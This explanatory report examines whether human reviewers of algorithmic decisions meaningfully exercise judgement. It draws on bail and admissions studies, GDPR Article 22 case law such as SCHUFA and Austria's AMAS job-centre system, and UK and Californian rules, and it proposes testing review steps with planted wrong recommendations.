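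The algorithm itself was only slightly better than chance, which makes the comparison with chance weaker evidence against the judges. If the city had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% would have got into trouble. If it had released only the people the algorithm recommended, just over 80% of defendants, the figure would have been 13.8%. A judge could easily lose that 0.9-point advantage. The 69% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points.

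The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't fully explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. They overrode the algorithm at a similar rate to the other judges, and for people who looked similar on paper. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other characteristic, including years of experience, predicted performance.

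The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people. An adviser who has just seen a "high prospects" client return after a year without work could overreact to the next file in the same way.

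About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to offend. The judges who predicted better were generally fairer too, so in this court at least, the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for equal treatment.

These results depend on the method for filling in the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues calculate that without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant. Their estimate of 90% held up well when they changed how they extrapolated and when they gave more weight to serious crimes. But it would be wrong if many judges had aims other than preventing missed court dates and new arrests, although the law in that city did not allow other aims.

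The results don't give the city an easy rule. Banning overrides would lose the good judges' contribution, but the city couldn't let only the good judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

Research from other workplaces is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees, and another in which most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. In a trial at Georgia State University that Lee and colleagues describe, student advisers plausibly used information from outside the algorithm in about two-thirds of the cases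 where they stepped in.

### Different judges, different rules

When advisers disagree with the system for different reasons, clients with similar files get different decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency among 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who decided whether people charged mostly with more serious misdemeanours could go home without paying bail. The study examined the magistrates' own habits, not their response to a tool.

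For most magistrates, a short set of rules about factors such as age and earlier warrants predicted at least 85% of their decisions, excluding cases that no simple rule could explain. But the rules differed between magistrates. A magistrate reached the same decision in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

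Some of the unpredictable decisions had good reasons. Simple rules could not account for 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the files for a sample of these cases, every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that was missing from the database.

So unusual decisions often reflected something the magistrate knew, while ordinary ones depended heavily on who was on duty. A job centre could have both patterns at once. Marta's adviser might be right to override "low" because of the job offer, and still be applying a private rule about people over 55 to other clients.

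### Decisions with no single right answer

Bail decisions were easier for Angelova and colleagues to evaluate because the judges had one legal aim, which the researchers could measure. At sentencing, judges may consider several aims, which could explain why Virginia's judges made exceptions for young defendants with high risk scores. If one of those defendants reoffends, the judge's override was mistaken as a prediction. But the judge may have believed that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a later arrest can't prove that belief wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, the scores did not bring the public safety gains their designers had expected. That is a fair criticism of the scheme as a whole, but it doesn't show which sentences were errors.

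College admissions decisions have even less of a right answer, because a university is choosing a whole class and wants several things from it. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues avoided this problem because it tested only whether an applicant's chances depended on which of two equally defensible scores the officer happened to see.

The researchers used the same method to train two models, one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. An applicant's two scores differed by an average of 1.5 points out of 10. The scores differed most for applicants in the middle, where the decision was hardest. Marta's rating could also change from "low" to "medium" if her job centre retrained its model with one more year of records, even if nothing about her had changed.

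The researchers chose at random between two reasonable models because knowingly showing officers a worse score would have been unethical. The random choice still produced a fair comparison for the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed.

Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the margin of error extends to an increase of roughly one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, a large effect from the choice of training data.

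If officers did disregard the difference, they protected applicants from an arbitrary feature of the model. Applicants with higher scores were still more likely to get in with either model, probably because officers and models valued many of the same things. Both models had learned to predict the university's past admissions decisions, so an officer who disagreed with them might have been making a mistake or correcting one from those earlier decisions.

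## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

An organisation in the EU can satisfy data protection law even if its advisers make its decisions worse, because the legal test is whether a person really took part in a decision, not how well they did so. However, a job centre whose advisers rightly accept almost every recommendation may struggle to show that they decide anything.

### Why it matters who decides

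Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or their work. Marta's "low" rating is profiling, but whether Article 22 covers it depends largely on what her adviser does.

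According to the Court of Justice, the article is a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation may fully automate a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as health data. The person also has a right to information, which CK relied on against Dun & Bradstreet.

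If an adviser takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. The job centre still needs a legal basis for using Marta's data and still has to correct errors in it, but the decision doesn't have to fit one of the article's exceptions. Marta also can't use Article 22 to demand that a human look at her case, because the law considers that the adviser already has.

An organisation therefore avoids a lot of trouble by putting an employee between the system and the client, and has a reason to overstate that employee's role. Palmiotto argues that the legal categories also fit real systems badly, because many systems assist human decision-makers rather than replace them.

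### The regulators' test

The usual test comes from guidelines on automated decisions and profiling that the EU's data protection authorities adopted jointly in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a person. The review has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

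Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result.

Marta's adviser can select "medium" and probably has enough training to do so. The requirement to consider "all the relevant data" is harder to meet. An adviser who sees only the word "low" clearly fails it, and one who reads the whole file might pass. But the system made its mistake in Marta's case because the job offer isn't in the file, and the guidelines don't make clear whether an adviser has to ask about facts that nobody has recorded.

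The word "routinely" is also hard to apply. An adviser who trusts a system that is right 95% of the time will routinely accept its recommendations, and so will one who never reads the file. Under the guidelines, the difference between them is their influence on the result, but an outsider can't see that influence in a list of accepted recommendations.

### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice made the test harder to pass in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

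The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

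The judgment doesn't specify how strongly is too strongly. A high rate of agreement between advisers and the system can mislead, because the rate can be the same whether the system's rating changes few outcomes or many. Suppose a job centre's system rates 1,000 people "low" and the advisers keep 960 of those ratings, so the records show 96% agreement. If the advisers would still have classed 940 of these people as "low" after talking to them, even with "medium" on the screen, the rating changed the outcome for only about 20. If they would have classed 100 as "low", it changed the outcome for about 860.

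Telling these situations apart takes an experiment like Lee and colleagues' college admissions study, which randomised which score the officer saw. Courts rarely have such evidence, so they mostly have to judge from how the organisation has arranged the work.

### The Austrian job-centre system

The legal case closest to Marta's is *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof). It describes AMAS, a system that the public employment service (AMS) had been developing since 2016. AMAS used ten kinds of information about a jobseeker, including age group, sex, education, health restrictions, care duties and previous career. It used these to calculate the probability that the person would spend a certain number of days in work within a certain period, and placed them in a group with high, medium or low chances.

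According to PPC Land, a trade news site, people in the medium group could receive every kind of support. Those in the low group could receive 90% to 95% of the measures, but not the expensive specialist training. The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, banned AMAS unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it thought the guidelines did not bind the AMS, so outsiders could not enforce them, and it could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the profile alone.

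The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The court considered the guidelines binding within the AMS. They required advisers to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The data protection authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the calculated value routinely. The court treated whether an organisation makes its staff follow a process as separate from whether the process is lawful. On that reasoning, an organisation could defend almost any review step by writing good instructions for it.

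Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this ruling aside. It agreed with the AMS that Austrian law allowed it to process the data, including the health data. But it held that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, since the lender in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The training and instructions might show that advisers would not rely exclusively on AMAS, but they did not show that AMAS wouldn't be decisive.

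Under the regulators' guidelines, an organisation could point to an employee who did some real work on the case. Since the Austrian judgment, it also has to show that this work can change the outcome. A sincere half-hour conversation with Marta would not be enough if the adviser still left her category to the system.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the SCHUFA judgment to the AMS even though the AMS both calculated the score and used it. It reasoned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 through what may be a purely formal separation between the calculation and the decision. The Court of Justice was arguably trying to close a gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it, whereas the AMS could have explained its own system to anyone who asked. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's reasoning still seems right, because the harm to a jobseeker is the same whether the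 job centre or another company calculates the score.

The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers would consider, how much weight it would have, or how the AMS intended them to use the result. The answers mattered because the law governing the AMS did not authorise automated decisions, so if AMAS was decisive, the service would have needed a legal basis elsewhere.

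### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time with findings about how the advisers were to work. In the account by PPC Land, these arrangements persuaded it:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their chances.
- They had the power, and in some cases a duty, to depart from the calculated value.
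- The system gave them detailed reasons for each classification.
- Each regional office had an "AMAS representative" who ran plausibility checks when an adviser doubted a result.
- Once an adviser had corrected a value, the system could not overwrite the correction.
- The AMS monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if someone always accepted the result.

AMAS distinguished only three levels of education and ignored motivation, debts and housing problems, so the training also told advisers that they had to assess these themselves. If an adviser and a jobseeker disagreed about the jobseeker's chances, the adviser had to record the disagreement and explain their own view. Jobseekers could also complain to an ombudsperson.

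The interview is probably the most valuable of these arrangements because it gives advisers information that the system lacks. But it only had to come before the adviser's assessment, not before the adviser saw the system's result. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof describes the AMAS result as a starting point for the conversation, so an adviser might well have read "low" before the interview began. Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong estimate is more misleading when people see it first.

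The detailed reasons also have a drawback, because explanations often lead people to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The plausibility checks are more useful because they involve a second person who knows the system. An adviser who suspects that the system gives a factor the wrong weight, rather than that it has a fact wrong, can raise the problem with that person.

The duty to depart from the system's value changes the adviser's position more than a power would. An adviser with only a power has to justify using it, but one with a duty may also have to answer for accepting a wrong recommendation. The AMS also meant to look for advisers who made no changes, which adds to the risk of always agreeing with the system. Poland's software, by contrast, warned counsellors that it recorded their changes.

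### Rules and a pilot

The AMS ran AMAS only as a voluntary pilot, starting at the end of 2018, and suspended it before the planned launch. The court therefore could not examine how advisers behaved under compulsory use, and based its ruling on the rules, the training and the pilot.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a system's recommendations without using their own discretion. According to PPC Land, the court saw "no indications that the consultants would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor". That is unsurprising, because advisers who use a tool voluntarily while its developers are still trying it out are under less pressure to follow it than they would be with a full waiting room and a manager who expects results.

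There may be no way to check now. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, says that the ban forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. That presumably included any records of how often advisers in the pilot had changed a result. (PPC Land reports that the pilot continued until the legal position was clear, which is hard to square with the deletion.)

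Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) adds that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The EU agency also says the ruling supports continued use of the tool, but the AMS has no plans to use it. Kopf says too much time has passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations behind AMAS.

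The ruling is still a useful guide for other employment services, but only to which arrangements they should set up. An organisation that copied all six but gave its advisers five minutes per person would quite possibly get a different result in court from the AMS.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such signs and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. The court accepted that description and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

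The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before the company deactivated their accounts. In data-access cases decided the same day, the court also treated several other processes at Uber and its rival Ola as automated decisions, including Ola's scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

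Uber's two-person rule looks at least as strict as anything in the Austrian guidelines. The outcomes differ partly because the AMS advisers had to talk to the person and Uber's employees did not. An Uber reviewer who sees only the trip data the software flagged has little evidence to weigh against it. A driver might have explained a strange route in one sentence, just as Marta could explain her fourteen months.

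The timing of the cases mattered too. The Dutch court could ask what Uber's employees had done about particular drivers, and Uber had to answer with evidence. In Austria there were no such decisions to examine, so the question was what advisers would do if they followed the rules. Courts that hear a case before a system starts will nearly always have to judge it from the written rules. But if they wait for better evidence, somebody has to lose a course or a job first.

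### The new British rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles change "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as quoted by Inside Privacy.

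An organisation in the UK can now generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. The old approach still applies to sensitive data, which organisations may use for such decisions only in narrow circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. AMAS used data on health restrictions, so a British copy of it would probably fall under the stricter rule.

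The human role still determines whether any of this applies. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22A, anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which sounds like a milder version of the SCHUFA test. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation that certain arrangements do or don't count as meaningful, so ministers could eventually settle some of these arguments.

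The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. In the draft, it asks for active involvement from someone with the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. It rejects the common argument that designing the system counts as involvement, because designers finish their work before any real decision exists and so can't directly influence a particular outcome. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due later in 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

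The ICO also talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main conclusion, that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions".

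The employers took part voluntarily, and any with something to hide could decline, so practice at other employers may be worse. ICO (2026), a draft assessment of what the guidance would cost and achieve, also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In theory, the British change should make employers more honest. Under Article 22, a company that admitted its recruiter simply approved the tool's decisions might have had to stop using the tool. Now it can usually admit this and offer the safeguards. The ICO collected its evidence before the new articles took effect, so that evidence can't show whether employers have responded in this way. Employers may still call their tools "decision support" to avoid paying for the safeguards.

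### How other rules describe the reviewer

California probably has the clearest definition. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The rules apply if a business uses a system's output without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

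All three parts of the definition concern the individual reviewer. The second requires the reviewer to act, so a business can't meet it by giving an employee access to an applicant's documents that the employee never opens. But the definition doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs for the analysis, or what happens to a reviewer who changes too many decisions. It also applies to businesses but not to public job centres.

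The Dutch data protection authority pays more attention to working conditions. Its guidance on meaningful human intervention, published for consultation in March 2025, covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. It counts time pressure among the things that can make a review symbolic, which would have been relevant to the Polish counsellors' five-minute interviews.

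Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

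These duties are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They don't replace Article 22. A supplier can satisfy Article 14 by building a good override button, but the job centre's decisions can still be solely automated if staff never use it or use it only for the wrong reasons.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The new text would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That clarification would help banks more than job centres. The proposal would not define human involvement.

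The proposal is part of a larger package of changes to digital law. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, notes in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the package goes well beyond technical adjustments. The authority expects negotiations between the EU's governments and Parliament to take at least two to three years.

Governments can also use the existing exception for decisions that national law authorises. *No human required*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, describes an Austrian bill that would let authorities use AI systems to issue binding decisions that no person has checked. The group opposes the bill, so its description is not neutral. But such a law would have to include safeguards, among them the right to human intervention, and jobseekers would at least know that a machine made the decision. If her adviser's review is weak, Marta gets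 neither those safeguards nor a real decision by the adviser.

### What an organisation can prove on paper

None of these legal tests matches the four conditions for real disagreement exactly. The table shows what kind of evidence each condition needs.

| Condition | What documents can show | What only conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | A rule that advisers interview people first and can check other records | Whether they ask, and whether the answers ever change a decision |
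| Time and skill | Training records and the planned length of appointments | The minutes they actually spend, and whether they recognise a wrong result |
| Authority to change the result | A written power or duty, and a button that works | Whether managers let advisers use it |
| No penalty for using it | A promise not to punish honest mistakes | What happens to advisers after overrides that go wrong |

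Authority is the easiest condition to document, and every test in this section includes it in some form. Skill is nearly as easy to document, although a certificate of attendance doesn't show that an adviser can spot a false entry in Marta's file. The regulators' guidelines and the Californian rules cover information by requiring the reviewer to consider everything relevant. Time gets much less attention, though the Dutch guidance is the main exception.

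Conduct also gives firmer evidence about time than about the other conditions, at least when reviews are very short. If a company's log shows an average of 1.2 seconds per case, as Cigna's reportedly did, the review isn't meaningful, however well trained the reviewers are. A log that shows twenty minutes proves much less, since the adviser may have spent most of that time explaining the system's decision to the client.

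The override rate has a similar weakness. Suppose an attentive adviser would rightly override one recommendation in twenty. The chance that this adviser accepts 50 in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a manager who stepped in at that point would wrongly suspect some attentive advisers. After 100 cases, the chance falls to 0.6%. Monitoring of the Austrian kind can therefore work, but only over many cases. Careless advisers can also evade it by making two or three arbitrary overrides a month, which is enough to look independent.

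A regulator could learn more by asking why advisers overrode the system. If their notes mention payslips and job offers, they are using information that the system lacked. If they write only "professional judgement" in every note, the regulator can't tell why they disagreed with it.

The legal tests are weakest on the penalties an adviser may face for disagreeing with the system. The AI Act's requirement of "support" might cover protection from an angry manager, and the AMS's monitoring made constant acceptance a little risky. Otherwise, the tests concern whether an adviser can change the decision and largely leave out what happens to advisers who do. This is one reason some critics, including the scholar Ben Green, doubt that requiring human oversight protects people from bad systems.

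If a manager quietly forbade advisers to override the system, a court would find out only if an adviser testified about it or someone noticed that overrides had suddenly stopped.

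## How to test and design a review step so that disagreement is possible

An organisation can test its review step by showing advisers some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. This takes more work than looking up the override rate, but the override rate doesn't show whether advisers can disagree with the system.

### What an override rate can't show

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. This may be because the tool is very good, or because the officers have stopped thinking for themselves. The table shows three invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override 5% of the recommendations.

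| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Corrective overrides | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the system alone | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy after review | 100% | 81% | 90% |

Office A has an accurate system and excellent advisers. Office B has a poor system, and its advisers miss most of the errors. Office C would do better without review.

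To tell these offices apart, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong. With real clients, it finds this out late or never, so it needs some test cases with known answers.

### Planting wrong recommendations

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly adding mistakes to a system's advice to see whether people notice. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI, suggests a related "mystery shopping" exercise with deliberately misleading information. Both are proposals, so the steps below are reasonable but unproven.

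The organisation starts with cases whose right answer it can establish without the system. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends keeping a verified copy of each case and then making a single known change. A job centre could take a closed file in which payslips settle the work history, delete nine months of work from the register entry and run the system again. If the category drops from medium to low, the job centre has a wrong recommendation with a known cause. If it changed three entries instead, it couldn't tell which one an adviser had noticed.

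The planted errors also have to be realistic. Hunter and colleagues advise against obvious mistakes, but each planted error has to matter enough that missing it is a real failure. If nobody knows how large an error has to be to meet that standard, testers can plant errors of different sizes and see which ones reviewers miss. Past corrections are probably the best source of ideas for these errors.

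For a job centre, the errors should match the ways a recommendation can be wrong. One test file might contain a false entry, like Marta's fourteen months. Another might leave out a job offer, which a colleague playing the client mentions only if the adviser asks about plans. In a third, which tests for omission errors, the system might rate someone "high prospects" although they can work only in the mornings. A test with only false entries would not show whether advisers catch the other two kinds of error.

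A language model can produce many errors for testing a review step. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user about which heart condition causes a particular sound, and it gave a wrong answer with a plausible reason. However, an error written to deceive may be harder or easier to spot than one a system makes by itself.

The test should also include unaltered cases where the system's recommendation is correct, because otherwise an adviser who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Files with planted errors should be rare, since advisers who expect an error in every fourth file will check more carefully than they normally do.

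Finally, the organisation has to prevent test errors from causing real harm. Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk. An unannounced test during normal work shows how people really behave, but an error could slip through and hurt someone. A test in a training room is safer but less informative. They suggest that managers time tests to avoid emergencies, and that nobody should run live tests in the most dangerous settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons.

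A job centre can run a fairly realistic test of its review step with little risk by putting invented clients into the normal queue and blocking any letter or payment that would follow. It should never alter the system's recommendation for a real client such as Marta to see whether her adviser notices. Reviewing invented clients still takes advisers' time away from real ones.

### Reading the results

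Suppose 25 advisers each receive eight test files over a month, two with planted wrong recommendations and six with right ones. Together they catch 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations (30%) and override 6 of the 150 right ones (4%).

These figures are rough estimates. The 95% intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the results reasonably well, are about 19% to 44% for the errors and about 2% to 8% for the mistaken overrides. The job centre would need about 200 planted errors to halve the width of the first interval. Both intervals are too narrow if most of the misses came from a few advisers or from one especially difficult file.

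The test gives almost no information about individual advisers, so a ranking based on its results would mostly reflect luck. An adviser who caught three out of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, and in this example each adviser saw only two.

The job centre should report the two rates separately and apply them to the system's real error rate. If one real recommendation in ten is wrong, advisers with these rates would correct 30 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce 36. By the accuracy condition given earlier, the review would do slightly more harm than good, though the intervals are wide enough that it might instead do some good. Hunter and colleagues count people as passing if they reject the planted mistakes. Used alone, that test would favour advisers who override too much.

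Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish error detection from synergy, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone. Planted errors measure detection. To test for synergy, the job centre also has to give the same files to some advisers without a recommendation. This comparison is also needed because an adviser who misses a planted error might have got the case wrong anyway.

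Records of how long advisers spent on a case and which evidence they opened help to explain the misses. An adviser who accepted the false work history in forty seconds without opening the register didn't check it. If they spent ten minutes and opened everything, they probably checked it in the wrong way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people supervising a software-writing AI. They missed defects but were confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defects. An adviser who opens every document out of habit could make the same mistake.

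A third possibility is that the adviser noticed the error and accepted it anyway. The job centre can find this out by asking afterwards, as long as the answer can't get the adviser into trouble. If several advisers say "I saw it, but I had already changed four this month", the job centre knows the problem lies with its managers. It could also tell half of the advisers to look for errors and compare them with the rest. If the advisers told to look catch 70% of the errors and the others catch 30%, the advisers have the skill but don't use it in normal work.

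Hunter and colleagues suggest first warning people who miss errors, then sending them on a course if they keep missing them. They also caution that the tests could make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice. In their plan, an organisation reconsiders its procedures if failures are widespread. It would be better to examine the procedures first, because a small test can show that a review step is failing long before it can show that a particular adviser is. The EDPS likewise recommends looking for root causes, such as too many alerts, before asking why an individual didn't stop a failure.

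Planted errors work best for questions of fact. Nobody can plant an error in how much Marta's age should count, because people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about fairness, where people can dispute what counts as a correct decision, and concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove automation bias. That conclusion seems fair for the weight given to age, but too pessimistic for a false work history, because a planted error can test whether the adviser catches it.

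### A second adviser who hasn't seen the answer

For questions of judgement, an organisation can ask a second adviser to assess the same person. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second adviser checks the first's decision. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing what the other thinks. The parallel version is better for testing, because a second adviser who reads the first one's decision can anchor on it, just as the first may have anchored on the system's.

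Measuring the system's influence also requires hiding the recommendation from the second adviser. Suppose a job centre draws 200 files at random, including accepted ones. The original advisers chose the system's category in 96% of them, and the blind reviewers did so in 70%. If the job centre assigned cases and reviewers at random, the 26-point gap suggests that seeing the recommendation changes about a quarter of the decisions. This test is a cheaper and rougher version of the college admissions experiment.

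The gap doesn't show who was right. If the system is better than the advisers, its influence improves their decisions. Two advisers can also agree because they share a prejudice about people over 55. A blind reviewer who sees only the file will miss the job offer, so the comparison is fair only if the reviewer also talks to Marta. A second interview doubles the cost, so a job centre could do this for a sample of people but probably not for everyone.

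The EDPS points out that reviewers usually look at sampled decisions after they take effect, when harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample get no protection. It recommends samples that represent different groups and more frequent checks where the system's outputs are less certain.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Tests show whether advisers catch errors, but don't make them better at it. The simplest design change is to hide the system's recommendation until the adviser has talked to the client and recorded their own view, so that the recommendation can't influence that view.

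In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) considers it promising to prompt reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. He cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that prompts of this kind can improve the decisions people make with an algorithm. But in the more recent courtroom experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who had judged first were not significantly better at resisting the wrong estimate once they saw it.

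In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the odds that students would give up their first answer for the system's were about 42% lower for each extra point on the five-point confidence scale. This suggests that judging first may help an adviser who has good grounds for "medium", but would also entrench one who is confidently wrong. Because every student judged first, the experiment can't show whether doing so improved their final answers.

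Caseworkers at the employment service in Fribourg all recorded their own forecast first, which shows that real offices can work this way. But because there was no group that skipped this step, that study also doesn't test whether it helps. The main drawback is the extra time. Two more minutes on each of twenty files would add forty minutes to the adviser's day.

The best argument for asking advisers for a prior decision may be that it leaves a record. The EDPS suggests doing this, at least when there is no hurry, partly to detect automation bias. If the notes show that an adviser moved from "medium" to "low" in 45 out of 50 conflicts and hardly ever gave a new reason, the job centre can tell how much the recommendation sways that adviser, without running a separate experiment. It still has to compare the adviser's decisions with known outcomes or planted cases to find out whether the changes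 were improvements.

### Asking what the adviser checked

Managers can hold advisers responsible for how they reviewed a case rather than for whether they agreed with the system. A supervisor would check whether Marta's adviser opened the register, asked her about the gap and wrote down her answer. An adviser who did all this has done the job well, whether they accepted "low" or chose "medium", and even if the choice later turns out to be wrong.

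The mechanism is plausible because it removes the advantage of agreeing. But it can also lead advisers to open documents without reading them, since opening is easier to record than reading. Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough either, since it had no significant effect on the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied.

If advisers have to give reasons only when they override the system, as in Poland and at the UK Home Office, agreeing with it is always quicker. An organisation can remove that difference by requiring equal justification for both decisions. For an adviser with twenty files a day, writing for five minutes on each would take an hour and forty minutes, which is too long for a busy job centre. One line on what the adviser checked, such as "asked about the gap, saw payslips", might take thirty seconds, or ten minutes a day. The job centre could then ask for a fuller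 account in a random tenth of cases, whatever the decision.

Agencies already use the one-sided version. Green mentions rules that require written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, including at the Allegheny child-protection hotline, and lists them among practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The obvious faults of the one-sided version are not evidence that the two-sided version works. Advisers could paste the same line into every file, and a supervisor would notice only after reading enough of them.

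### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If advisers have too little time to review every case properly, an organisation can let the system decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and flags 200 cases as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. Advisers who had five minutes for each of the 1,000 cases would then have 25 minutes for each of the 200, but nobody would review the other 800, which include the remaining 40 errors.

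Cohen and colleagues used answers students had already given in their second puzzle experiment to calculate how such a rule would have done. The rule accepted the system's answer when the system's first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students' own decisions. The rule would have accepted 95% of the system's right answers, up from 76%, but corrected only 31% of the wrong ones, down from 38%. Overall accuracy would have been higher because the rule prevented more mistaken overrides than corrective ones. Nobody has yet made decisions under the rule.

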